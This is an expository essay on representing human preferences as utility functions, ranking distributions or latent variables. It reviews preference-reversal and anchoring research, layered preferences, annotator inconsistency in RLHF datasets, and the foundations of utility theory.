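# Representing human preferences as utility functions, rankings or latent variables

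## What a representation of preferences has to do

A preference is a comparative evaluation in which a person rates one thing as better than another, either overall or in some respect. Economists use preferences to explain what people buy, philosophers base theories of welfare on them, and AI developers train language models and recommender systems to satisfy them. All three groups need a representation of preferences, which is a mathematical or verbal object that stands for a person's preferences and can be used to answer questions such as which of two jobs she would take, or how much pay she would give up for a shorter commute.

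Three families of representation are in wide use. Utility functions assign a number to each option. Ranking distributions assign a probability to each possible ordering of the options. Latent variables are unobserved quantities that an analyst infers from what people do or say. The families differ in what they can describe, how hard they are to learn from data, and how well they fit the evidence for constructed preferences, which people form only when asked or when they have to choose.

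### The basic vocabulary

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a preference belongs to someone and sets one item against another. "Ana prefers coffee to tea" therefore reports a preference, but "Coffee is good" does not, because it names neither a person nor an alternative. The items also have to be specified carefully. Whether Ana prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants a fire or a shelter, so she is really comparing the results she can get from them. And "Ana prefers a dog to a cat" might mean that she prefers a dog alone to a cat alone or, if she already has a cat, that she prefers having both animals to having just the cat. Formal work usually avoids this ambiguity by fixing a set of options of which she can have only one.

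The verb "prefers" is also ambiguous. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it can mean a disposition to choose an option, a greater liking for it, or a judgement in its favour, all things considered. These can differ within one person, such as a smoker who reaches for a cigarette, hardly enjoys it, and thinks she would do better without it.

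Most formal treatments start from one relation, "at least as good as", written ≽. If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, the person strictly prefers A. If both hold, she is indifferent. If neither holds, she has a preferential gap, meaning that she prefers neither option but doesn't find them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to one with material security but no political freedom. Completeness is the assumption that such gaps never occur. People often get by without complete preferences, since someone who knows her favourite among five options doesn't need to rank the other four.

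Transitivity is the assumption that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. People's preferences can violate it when differences are too small to notice. For example, the first of a thousand cups of coffee has no sugar, and each later cup has one grain more than the cup before it. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a person who likes her coffee black is indifferent between each cup and the next, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

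The best-known defence of transitivity concerns what a person ought to prefer. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She takes A to a shop, trades it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and leaves with the stamp she brought and thirty cents less. The argument requires that each swap is worth some money to her regardless of what she has already paid. But a collector who notices the pattern could stop trading, so the argument does not settle whether even ideally rational people must have transitive preferences, let alone actual people.

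Ordinal information covers only which option is better. Cardinal information also covers how much better it is, relative to other differences. Temperatures in Celsius are cardinal in this sense, because 43°C exceeds 41°C by as much as 29°C exceeds 27°C. In 1909, the economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that social scientists should keep to ordinal comparisons because nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure. Later theorists reintroduced cardinal measures based on choices among gambles.

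Elicitation is any procedure that gets people to express preferences, such as having them choose, name a price, give a rating or talk. Much of the theory assumes procedure invariance, which means that equivalent ways of asking yield the same preference order. The evidence for constructed preferences counts against this assumption.

### Three families

A utility function assigns a number to every option, with higher numbers for better options. The numbers can be used to compare any two options, and to predict a choice by finding the available option with the highest number. Only the order of the numbers matters if the function is ordinal, but the distances between them also matter if it is cardinal. Reward models in AI training are utility functions learned to score outputs and predict which ones people prefer.

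A ranking distribution gives a probability to every possible order of the options. Three options, for example, have six possible orders. The probability that a person ranks tea above coffee is the sum of the probabilities of the orders in which tea comes higher. A spread of probability across several orders can represent a person whose order changes from day to day or an observer's uncertainty about an order that never changes, and one cannot tell which from the probabilities alone.

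Analysts use latent variables when they want to infer what lies behind a person's choices. For example, how much a woman cares about her health may show in her groceries, her running log and what she tells a friend. In a latent-variable model, one hidden quantity influences all three, and the analyst infers it from them. This requires an assumption about how the quantity produces the evidence, and a wrong assumption yields a wrong answer however much data the analyst collects. Latent variables overlap with the other representations, since a utility inferred from choices is itself latent. But they can also represent things other than the value of an option, such as a goal, a trait or the weight a person gives to some concern.

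### Preferences in layers

The discussion so far has assumed that each person has one set of preferences. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a single ordering mixes values with impulse purchases, addiction and passing fads. If someone puts her career before her relationships, the ordering is the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure.

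Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order from second-order desires in 1971, as notes for a Pomona College philosophy course explain. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' cravings in order to understand them, but does not want to take the drug. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire actually move one to act, which the doctor lacks. An unwilling addict has a second-order volition because she wants to act on her desire to abstain, but she acts on the craving instead. An addict Frankfurt calls a wanton may also feel torn between taking the drug and not taking it, but has no view about which desire should prevail.

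Both addicts take the drug, and both may have the same first-order desires. Neither a record of their choices nor a ranking of "take it" and "leave it" by strength of desire would distinguish them. They differ in their preferences about their desires. A representation that covers only actions or outcomes cannot capture that difference unless someone adds the desires themselves to the list of options.

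It is less clear that higher-order desires should override other desires. One question in the Pomona notes is why we should stop at the second order, since a person can also have desires about her second-order desires. Another is whether someone might be freer when acting on a desire she wishes she did not have. A plausible example is a woman who wants to paint but was brought up to be ashamed of wanting to.

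Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper on AI systems that influence what their users want, divide preferences differently. They distinguish four layers, which a person holds at once and which can point in different directions:

- **Short-term wants** are urges for comfort, pleasure or relief. They are strongest when the reward is immediate, which is why people put off tasks that they sincerely planned to do.
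- **Instrumental goals** rank actions by how well they serve some end. People tend to keep the end and swap the means, as when a runner with a sore knee takes up swimming.
- **Identity** covers plans, standards and commitments that express who a person takes herself to be, and that persist across situations.
- **Values** are abstract orientations such as security, achievement and benevolence. Research across many countries finds that people organise their values around a small set of these.

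Kanwal and Tran assemble the layers from separate literatures in psychology, economics and sociology. They offer no test that would show there are four layers rather than three or six, and their mathematical model does not settle how to divide them. They also cite Frankfurt under identity, which changes his idea somewhat. An urge and a commitment to being a good daughter can both rank the same evenings out, whereas Frankfurt's second-order volition ranks the urge against the commitment. The four layers are best treated as a working inventory, which is enough to show why a single list may mislead.

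Mara, an invented person, has a free evening and can watch a series (S), go for a run (R) or visit her mother (V). Three of her layers are relevant to the choice, and each one ranks and scores the options.

| Layer | Ranking, best first | Score of S | Score of R | Score of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants | S, R, V | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Fitness goal | R, V, S | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Family values | V, S, R | 2 | 0 | 10 |

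The rankings are ordinal and the scores are cardinal. The table doesn't show whether ten points of want count for as much as ten points of value.

### Three criteria

Kanwal and Tran write that each layer can be a utility function, a distribution over rankings, or latent variables inferred from behaviour or language. They say the choice involves a trade-off between expressiveness, tractability and fidelity to the view that elicitation helps to form preferences. They do not work out this trade-off, and the three criteria are too vague to apply without a test for each.

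Expressiveness is the range of preference patterns that a representation can describe without distorting them. A representation can describe a pattern if some setting of it reproduces the pattern exactly. A single ranking of Mara's three options cannot reproduce her whole table, because it can match only one of her layers.

A representation is tractable to the extent that learning it and using it for decisions take little data and computation. We can check this by measuring how the amount of data to store, the number of questions to ask the person, and the number of steps to find the best option grow with the number of options. *Preference Handling in Combinatorial Domains* (Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues, 2008) treats these as separate requirements on a language for preferences, called succinctness, elicitation-friendliness and computational complexity. Separating them is useful because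 a compact representation can still be slow to compute with.

Fidelity is how well a representation matches the way preferences come about, including how elicitation shapes them. One test is to ask people the same question in two equivalent ways. If their answers differ, a faithful representation includes something that explains the difference. A plain table of utilities does not, so its user has to treat one answer as a mistake. Chevaleyre and colleagues have a related criterion, cognitive relevance, which favours languages that resemble the way people think about their preferences. They concede that it is harder to assess than their other criteria.

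Fidelity also differs from predictive fit, which is accuracy in forecasting choices. A model trained on thousands of menu choices may forecast the next one very well and still represent preferences as a stored ranking when the menu helped to produce them.

### The price of compactness

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that expressiveness, structure and tractability are in tension in any representation of preferences. They consider a representation with no structure, which just lists comparisons between whole possible histories of the universe and leaves gaps where the person has no preference. Such a list could express anything, but it would take up a vast amount of space and give little or no guidance on a choice it did not already contain. Attaching probabilities to the comparisons would not help with either problem.

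The difficulty arises well before the options are whole universes. Chevaleyre and colleagues consider a vote on ten yes-or-no issues, which might be ten building projects in a town. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible packages of projects, which make 523,776 pairs. A voter who took five seconds over each pair would need thirty days without sleep. If her preferences are complete and transitive, she has to compare fewer than ten thousand pairs, because a sorting procedure can infer the rest. If each project also adds a fixed amount to the value of a package, ten numbers are enough to represent her preferences. An eleventh project would create 1,024 new packages that the full list doesn't cover, but the sum would need only one more number to include them.

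The savings come from assumptions that can be false. One voter in Chevaleyre and colleagues' examples most prefers a new swimming pool without a tennis court, followed by the court without the pool, then neither, and finally both. No pair of fixed values can reproduce this ranking. She prefers either project alone to neither, so each must have a positive value, but then both together would get the highest total, and she ranks that option last. Adding a number for every pair of projects would capture her preferences, but it would also raise the count from 10 numbers to 55.

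Preferences are also harder to learn when their representation has little structure. Utility functions over long sequences of events can express a great deal, including the importance of keeping a promise made last year. But suppose a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges. A function that values apples above oranges explains the purchases, but so does one that assigns a score of one to exactly that sequence and zero to every other. Some useless function of this second kind will fit any record of purchases, however long. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this as a loss of identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data would not single out one version of the model. They conclude that much of the practical success of utility functions comes from people engineering them to be compact, and that any replacement should be compact too.

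The arithmetic behind this argument is hard to dispute, but how much the tension matters in a given case depends on people's actual preferences. Chevaleyre and colleagues note that the most expressive language is not always the most attractive, and that ideally a language would express exactly the preferences of interest and no others. If the value a voter places on any set of the ten projects is the sum of the values they place on each project, ten numbers represent those preferences fully. However, one has to commit to this structure before asking the voter most of the questions.

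Edelman and colleagues go further, arguing that nobody can choose which comparisons to ask about without a substantive theory of what values are. The possible comparisons are infinite, so anyone who elicits preferences has to pick a tiny subset. To find out whether a person cares about integrity, for instance, an interviewer might ask her about telling the truth when it is unkind or keeping a promise under pressure, but would pick those questions only if he already understood what integrity is. The argument seems right for integrity but too strong as a general claim. A program can choose the comparison whose result is most uncertain under its current model, without any view about what is worth caring about. However, it needs a model to do this, and that model already determines which patterns the answers can reveal.

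## Evidence that asking people shapes what they prefer

Procedure invariance requires, among other things, that the prices people name agree with the choices they make. Suppose Ana owns a ticket to play a gamble and says she would sell it for $5 but no less. If procedure invariance holds, she would choose the ticket over any smaller sum, choose any larger sum over the ticket, and be indifferent at exactly $5. If the least she would accept for another ticket is $4, she should also choose the first ticket over that one.

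As the psychologist Paul Slovic explains in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), we can describe a person as maximising utility only if her preferences stay the same across equivalent ways of eliciting them and equivalent descriptions of the options. Experimenters have tested both requirements many times, and people often fail to meet them. One of the best-studied failures occurs when people choose between two bets and then put a price on each.

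### Preference reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value (the average result over many plays). In each pair, the P bet offered a high probability of a small prize, and the $ bet offered a lower probability of a large prize. In one pair, the P bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the $ bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their expected values were $3.95 and $3.94.

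In the first experiment, 173 male students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play each one. They chose the P bet in 51% of cases but asked more for the $ bet in 88%. When a student had chosen the P bet, he later put a higher price on the $ bet 83% of the time. Students rarely chose the $ bet and then put a higher price on the P bet.

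In one further experiment, students named the highest price they would pay to play each bet. In another, 14 students played for real money, faced each pair three times, and heard their earlier answers before giving a final one. They set selling prices under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, in which the experimenter draws a random offer for the bet. If the offer is at least as high as the student's price, the student sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, he plays it. He does best by stating what the bet is worth to him, because a higher price could make him miss a good offer and a lower one could make him accept a bad offer.

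| Experiment | Students | $ bet priced higher after choosing the P bet | P bet priced higher after choosing the $ bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary money | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary money | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real money | 14 | 56% | 11% |

Near-indifference between the bets does not explain these results. Students in the first experiment rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4. When they chose the P bet, their ratings averaged 3.10 if they later reversed and 3.06 if they did not.

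Lichtenstein and Slovic also checked whether the students had one fixed preference and sometimes misreported it. In their model, a student truly prefers the P bet with probability *p*, and makes mistakes at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. To fit the three experiments, *p*(1 − *p*) would have to equal 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, but it can never exceed 0.25. This rules out simple slips, but not mistakes that are more likely in one direction than the other, which the model excludes by assumption.

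After the real-money experiment, the researchers tried to talk 11 of the students out of their reversals. Six changed an answer with little persuasion. Three did so only after the experimenter showed them that, like the stamp collector, they could lose money in a cycle of trades. Two refused to change any answers. One student explained that he did not evaluate bets in quite the same way as he chose between them, and that he was using "two different models".

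Economists saw the reversals as a threat to their theory of choice. David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit them in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). According to Slovic, they listed thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts, including that the earlier experimenters were psychologists, which might have made people behave oddly. They offered special incentives, controlled for the order of the tasks and for money already won, let people express indifference, and tested whether people were asking high prices out of a bargaining habit. The reversals persisted, and real incentives seemed to make them more common. Another sceptical economist, Robert Reilly, put the money on a desk in front of each person. The reversal rate in his study was somewhat lower than in Grether and Plott's, but still substantial.

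### Why prices and choices disagree

In a reversal, a person might prefer the P bet to the $ bet but price the P bet at $4 and the $ bet at $6. If each price is worth exactly as much to her as the bet, and her preferences are transitive, then she must prefer the $ bet, because she prefers $6 to $4. This contradicts her preference for the P bet, so either her preferences are not transitive, or her prices do not match her choices between bets and money, or both.

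Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman designed an experiment in 1990 to test whether preference reversals come from intransitive preferences or from violations of procedure invariance. Slovic reports that 10% of the reversals came from intransitive preferences and the other 90% from violations of procedure invariance. In nearly two-thirds of the reversals, people overpriced the $ bet, so they would have taken their own stated price over the bet if offered both. The term "overpriced" implies only that the choice and the price disagree, not that the choice was right and the price wrong.

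The leading explanation is that people give more weight to a feature of an option when they have to answer in the same units as that feature. A price is in dollars, so naming one draws attention to the prize. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people start from the amount they could win and then don't lower it enough to account for the odds. Their second experiment fits this account, because larger prizes raised the price people gave for the $ bet but did not affect how often they chose it.

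Slovic and two colleagues tested the explanation by replacing the cash prizes in some bets with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week of free films. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%, so matching units seem to account for much, but not all, of the effect. Reversals also occur without gambling. When people were offered either $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

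### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

Preference reversals show that two ways of asking about preferences can give conflicting results. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked whether people have a definite price in mind at all. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price and said whether they would buy each product at that price. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing that one of their answers might lead to a real purchase.

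The fifth of students with the lowest numbers would pay $16 on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the highest numbers would pay $56. For the other products, the highest fifth would pay about two to three times as much as the lowest. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and just as many valued a highly rated wine above a lower-rated one. They seemed to know which of two similar products they valued more without knowing what either was worth to them.

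Ariely and his co-authors call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. In their account, a person begins with a range of acceptable prices, such as $5 to $30 for an average wine and $10 to $50 for a rare one. If her number is 25, she could accept or refuse the average wine at $25 without contradicting her range, so something irrelevant may tip the decision. Once she has said yes, she uses that answer as a precedent. She must then be willing to pay at least $25 for either wine, and more for the rare one than for the average one. Her later answers look as if they come from stable preferences, although their overall level is partly accidental.

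The researchers then used an experience with no familiar market price. They played an unpleasant 30-second noise to 132 people, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. All of them then named the payment they would need to hear the noise for different lengths of time. People who had considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40. Everyone had just heard the noise, so not knowing what it was like cannot explain the gap. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same researchers, reports that people sometimes cannot tell whether an experience is good or bad even after sampling it.

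Later results on anchoring have been mixed. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, which combines data from earlier studies with new replications, describes the effect of arbitrary numbers on factual estimates as robust but findings on preferences as inconsistent. A replication of the noise experiment also found a smaller effect in cents. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, defends the original work. It points out that the length of the noise also had a smaller effect in the replication, so the anchor's effect was comparable in relative terms. It also argues that the original results are too strong to result from selective reporting, and reports successful repetitions of the social security experiment in a university class. The effect is probably real, but the threefold differences in price do not reliably indicate its usual size.

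### Three umpires

Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler compared three views of preference to three baseball umpires, in a passage that Slovic quotes at the start of his review. The first umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them, which corresponds to the view that people's values exist, as body temperature does, and that people report them with some bias. The second says he calls them as they are, which corresponds to people knowing their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says that pitches "ain't nothing till I call them", which corresponds to the view that values come into being when someone asks about them.

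Slovic thinks the evidence fits the last umpire best. It clearly counts against the view that people know their values directly, at least for prices, because someone who knew what a keyboard was worth to her would not let her social security number influence the price she gave. It is harder to rule out that people have values but report them with bias. A person might have a fixed value for a bet and overstate it whenever she has to name a price. Defenders of the view that preferences exist before anyone asks about them have developed this idea in several ways.

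### Do preferences settle with experience?

Plott later proposed that people have consistent preferences but have to discover them. The best argument for this is that the experiments use unfamiliar tasks. Few people have ever priced a gamble with a 33% chance of winning $16, so their first answers may not accurately reflect what they want. With practice, incentives and feedback, their answers should settle on the preferences they had all along.

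Some market experiments support him. Slovic reports that two teams, one of them Grether and Cox (1996, *The preference reversal phenomenon*), eliminated reversals by combining repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) describe the result more cautiously, as a reduction in the frequency of reversals. Either way, it is not clear that the traders discovered anything. A trader who loses money by being inconsistent can stop the losses by adopting any consistent ranking, whether or not it is the one she started with.

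Practice also makes preferences more stable without such penalties. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) paid 84 students to take part in an experiment with unpleasant sounds that differed in loudness, length and points earned for listening. One group only read descriptions of the sounds, and another also heard them. Two other groups chose which sounds to hear, one from pairs with real trade-offs and the other from pairs in which one option was plainly worse. All the students then compared a new set of sounds, and preferences settled fastest among those who had faced real trade-offs. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that people construct preferences when they enter a new domain and rely on more stable ones later.

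People can become more consistent even if they learn nothing new about the options. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, had 308 people choose from the same 15 sets of lotteries five times without telling them how any lottery turned out. By the last round, 57.5% made choices that fit a strict ranking of the lotteries, nearly twice as many as in the first. About a quarter behaved consistently across all 75 decisions once the researchers allowed for indifference, and around half of those were indifferent between at least two lotteries. So some apparent changes of mind may come from people who don't care which of two options they get.

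Coherent arbitrariness would also produce greater consistency. Ariely and his co-authors note that a person who remembered all her earlier choices and wanted to be transitive would never contradict herself. Separating the two accounts requires starting people from different arbitrary numbers and seeing whether practice brings their answers together. If people are discovering what they already preferred, the influence of the starting number should fade. In the noise experiments, it did not fade with experience, which is the best evidence against discovery in this literature. But the experience consisted of nine prices in a session of about 25 minutes, and years of buying groceries might have a different effect.

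### Inherent preferences and random variation

The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argues more modestly that people have inherent preferences, which influence what they will like before they encounter the options. For instance, whether a man will enjoy a bitter fruit he has never heard of may already depend on his sense of taste. He could not price the fruit sensibly before trying it, and the price he gave might depend on the question, but his reaction to the first bite would not be arbitrary. This view fits the finding that the students agreed about which wine was better but disagreed widely about its price. It is harder to reconcile with the finding that some people cannot tell whether an experience is pleasant even after having it.

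Preferences may instead exist but vary at random from moment to moment. In a 1951 experiment, people considered the same gambles on up to 14 occasions. One participant always refused when the prize was very small and always accepted when it was large, but his answers varied from one occasion to the next when it was in between.

Random variation can also favour one kind of reversal. A reasonable price for a P bet that pays at most $4 cannot exceed $4, but a $ bet that pays up to $16 has a wide range of reasonable prices. So someone who is unsure what the bets are worth and picks a reasonable price for each will often price the $ bet higher.

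Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, tested this explanation by valuing the same bets in two ways. People chose many times between a bet and various sums of money, and the researchers inferred the bet's value from how often people chose the bet. The same people also stated the value directly, under the standard incentives for honesty. The usual pattern of reversals was strong with the stated values but largely disappeared with the values inferred from repeated choices, where the remaining reversals were small.

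The choices themselves were fairly orderly and mostly satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if a person picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, she also picks A over C at least half the time. These results support representing choices as a stable order with some noise. But noise does not explain why people value bets more highly when they state a price, and Loomes and Pogrebna conclude that choosing and valuing involve very different mental processes.

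### Ratings used to train AI

Many AI developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People known as annotators rate or compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers train the language model to produce outputs that score well. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should first check whether the annotators' answers are preferences at all. They distinguish four types of response:

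| Type | What lies behind the answer | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Ask better questions and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or a fault in the task | Fix the task or screen annotators |
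| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | Train on it and allow for differences between people |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating an item later to detect non-attitudes and rewording it to detect constructed preferences. They also suggest reversing the order of the options and comparing answers to different items about the same value. None of these tests would detect that an annotator consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while others take it to mean "supportive".

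One study looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot responses from their own conversations, it found 683 pairs of very similar items rated by the same person. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 pairs, or 20%. This figure is hard to interpret because the responses were identical in only 65 of the 136 pairs, and people may reasonably score different responses differently.

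The more careful analysis covers 44 of these inconsistent pairs, each with the same prompt, response and model. One person rated a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They based these labels largely on the content, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. The labels are therefore interpretations. They also do not show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general, because the analysis included only inconsistent cases.

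In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. Three pairs of requests asked for much the same thing in different words, and 17% of the ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0. The average rating also differed by 15 points between the two reactor requests. For two questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the average changed by only one point. The wording seems to have shifted ratings in the same direction in the reactor case, while the changes in the software ratings look more like random variation.

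Ghafouri and colleagues then asked what would happen if developers left out inconsistent annotators. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of the same person's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as more harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. This is the gap between the two halves, although the paper describes it as the shift that filtering would cause. If the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about 6.5 points.

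Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering flips the majority judgement of whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, based on a simulation that repeatedly drew panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, 17 prompts changed label when only consistent annotators took part, and 11 changed when only inconsistent ones did. The choice of annotators therefore affects the labels of borderline requests, but these results don't show that filtering makes the labels more accurate. An annotator may also count as inconsistent because she distinguishes sharply between mild and serious requests on the same theme. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

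Inconsistency is good evidence that an answer does not express a settled preference, but consistency is weaker evidence that it does. The students whose social security numbers influenced how they priced wine were consistent about which wine was better, and they would probably have repeated their prices a minute later. A consistency test would not have detected the influence of those numbers.

### What a faithful representation would need

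If people know their values directly, a ranking or a table of utilities can represent their preferences accurately on its own, and anyone using it can treat conflicting answers as mistakes. This assumption may be roughly true for easy comparisons, such as between the keyboard and the trackball.

If people have values but report them with bias, the representation needs to include both the value of each option and how each way of asking distorts it. A preference reversal alone does not separate the values from the distortion, because an accurate choice with an inflated price would produce the same data as a biased choice with an accurate price. Separating them requires other evidence, such as how satisfied the person is later. If Plott is right, the representation should also give more weight to answers from people who know the options well. On Simonson's view, it should predict how someone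 will react to things she has never tried, even if it cannot predict what she would say about them now.

Preferences that vary randomly need to be represented with probabilities rather than a fixed order. But Loomes and Pogrebna's experiments suggest that a single set of probabilities is not enough to describe both the choices people make and the prices they state.

If people form preferences only when asked, a faithful representation has to include the question. Some formal models do this by taking the options, the procedure and the person's earlier answers, and returning the preference she would form. The representation also needs a way to record that she has no preference, so that a rating of "Hello" is not recorded as a fact about her values.

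Layered preferences need separate treatment because people can answer two questions differently when the questions aren't equivalent. If a friend asks Mara what she feels like doing this evening, she may say she wants to watch her series, but if he asks what she would be glad to have done by next week, she may say she wants to visit her mother. Neither answer has to be biased or invented on the spot, since the questions concern different layers. A faithful representation would keep both answers and record the question that prompted each.

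## Utility functions

A utility function gives an option the same number whether the person is choosing, pricing or rating, so it contains no information about which question the person was answering. The theory therefore takes the person's preferences as already settled and gives the conditions under which numbers can represent them.

### From an order to numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that preferences over a finite set of options have an ordinal utility function if and only if they are complete and transitive. One such function scores each option by the number of options, including itself, that it is at least as good as. In her wants layer, Mara ranks the series (S) above the run (R) and the run above visiting her mother (V), so S scores 3, R scores 2 and V scores 1. Transitivity ensures that a better option never scores lower, because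 S is at least as good as everything that R is at least as good as. Both conditions are necessary because any two numbers can be compared and their order is transitive, so no utility function can represent a preferential gap or the stamp collector's cycle.

Only the order of these scores is meaningful. Scores of 100, 2 and 1 would represent Mara's ranking equally well, so averaging them makes no sense. Suppose one coin toss leads to options with ordinal utilities of 2 or 4, and another to options with utilities of 0 or 5. The first toss has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the order of the four options unchanged but gives the second toss the higher average, 5 against 3.

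A threshold lets utilities represent people who cannot notice small differences. In the coffee example, suppose utility falls by one with each grain of sugar, and the drinker prefers one cup to another only if its utility is more than 50 higher. She is then indifferent between neighbouring cups but prefers the first to the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a threshold a just noticeable difference.

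Completeness and transitivity no longer guarantee that a utility function exists when the options form a continuum, such as all possible amounts of coffee and bread. Someone who always wants the bundle with more coffee, and considers bread only to break ties, has complete and transitive preferences. But a utility function for her would have to give each amount of coffee its own interval on the number line, and the line cannot hold that many separate intervals.

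Continuity rules out such cases. Debreu (1984) states in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode*, that a continuous utility function for bundles of goods exists if and only if the set of pairs (*x*, *y*) in which *y* is at least as good as *x* is closed. A preference therefore cannot flip at the limit of a sequence. The coffee lover's preference does flip, because she prefers 2.1, 2.01 or 2.001 cups without bread to two cups with a loaf, but ranks exactly two cups without bread below two cups with a loaf.

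If more of each good is always better, the function is simple to construct. For any bundle, there is a bundle with equal amounts of coffee and bread that the person considers exactly as good, and the amount of each good in it can serve as the original bundle's utility. If five cups and one loaf are as good to her as two of each, their utility is 2. Continuity guarantees that a matching bundle exists, since very small equal bundles are worse than the original and very large ones are better.

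Varma (1989), in *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*, cites a more general condition that applies to options of any kind: there must be a "countable order dense subset". Roughly, this is a numbered, possibly endless list of options such that, whenever a person prefers one option to another, some entry on the list separates the two. Without any such condition, one number per option may not be enough to represent the person's preferences. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, showed that it is always enough to give each option a sequence of numbers and compare the sequences as a dictionary compares words, letter by letter.

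### Utilities from gambles

Debreu's numbers still carry only order. To get distances between options, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences among lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. Write *p*A + (1 − *p*)C for a lottery that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise. Two of their four axioms are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the other two as follows, where A, B and C can be any lotteries:

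- **Independence:** A ≽ B if and only if *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≽ *p*B + (1 − *p*)C, for every *p* strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Continuity:** if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some *p* the person is indifferent between B and *p*A + (1 − *p*)C.

By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they rank every lottery by its expected utility under some utility function. A lottery's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

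The continuity axiom suggests a way to measure utility, called the standard gamble. An experimenter offers Mara a choice between a run (R) for certain and a spinner that gives her the series (S) with probability *p* and the visit (V) otherwise. She would probably choose the spinner at *p* = 0.9 and the run at *p* = 0.1, so the experimenter narrows the range until she is indifferent. Her wants scores of 10 for S, 4 for R and 0 for V imply that this happens at *p* = 0.4. An experimenter who doesn't know these scores can set S at 10 and V at 0, find that she is indifferent at 0.4, and calculate that R is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. Mara has to answer only from what she feels like doing, since her fitness goal and family values would otherwise affect the result.

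Independence makes this number useful for other gambles. Suppose a friend offers to toss a coin to decide between the series and the run. Mara is indifferent between the run and a 0.4 chance of S with V otherwise, so independence lets us substitute one for the other. The toss is then a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 chance of S, so its utility is 7. Any lottery over the three evenings can be reduced in this way to a chance of S with V otherwise, and Mara prefers the lottery with the higher chance of S.

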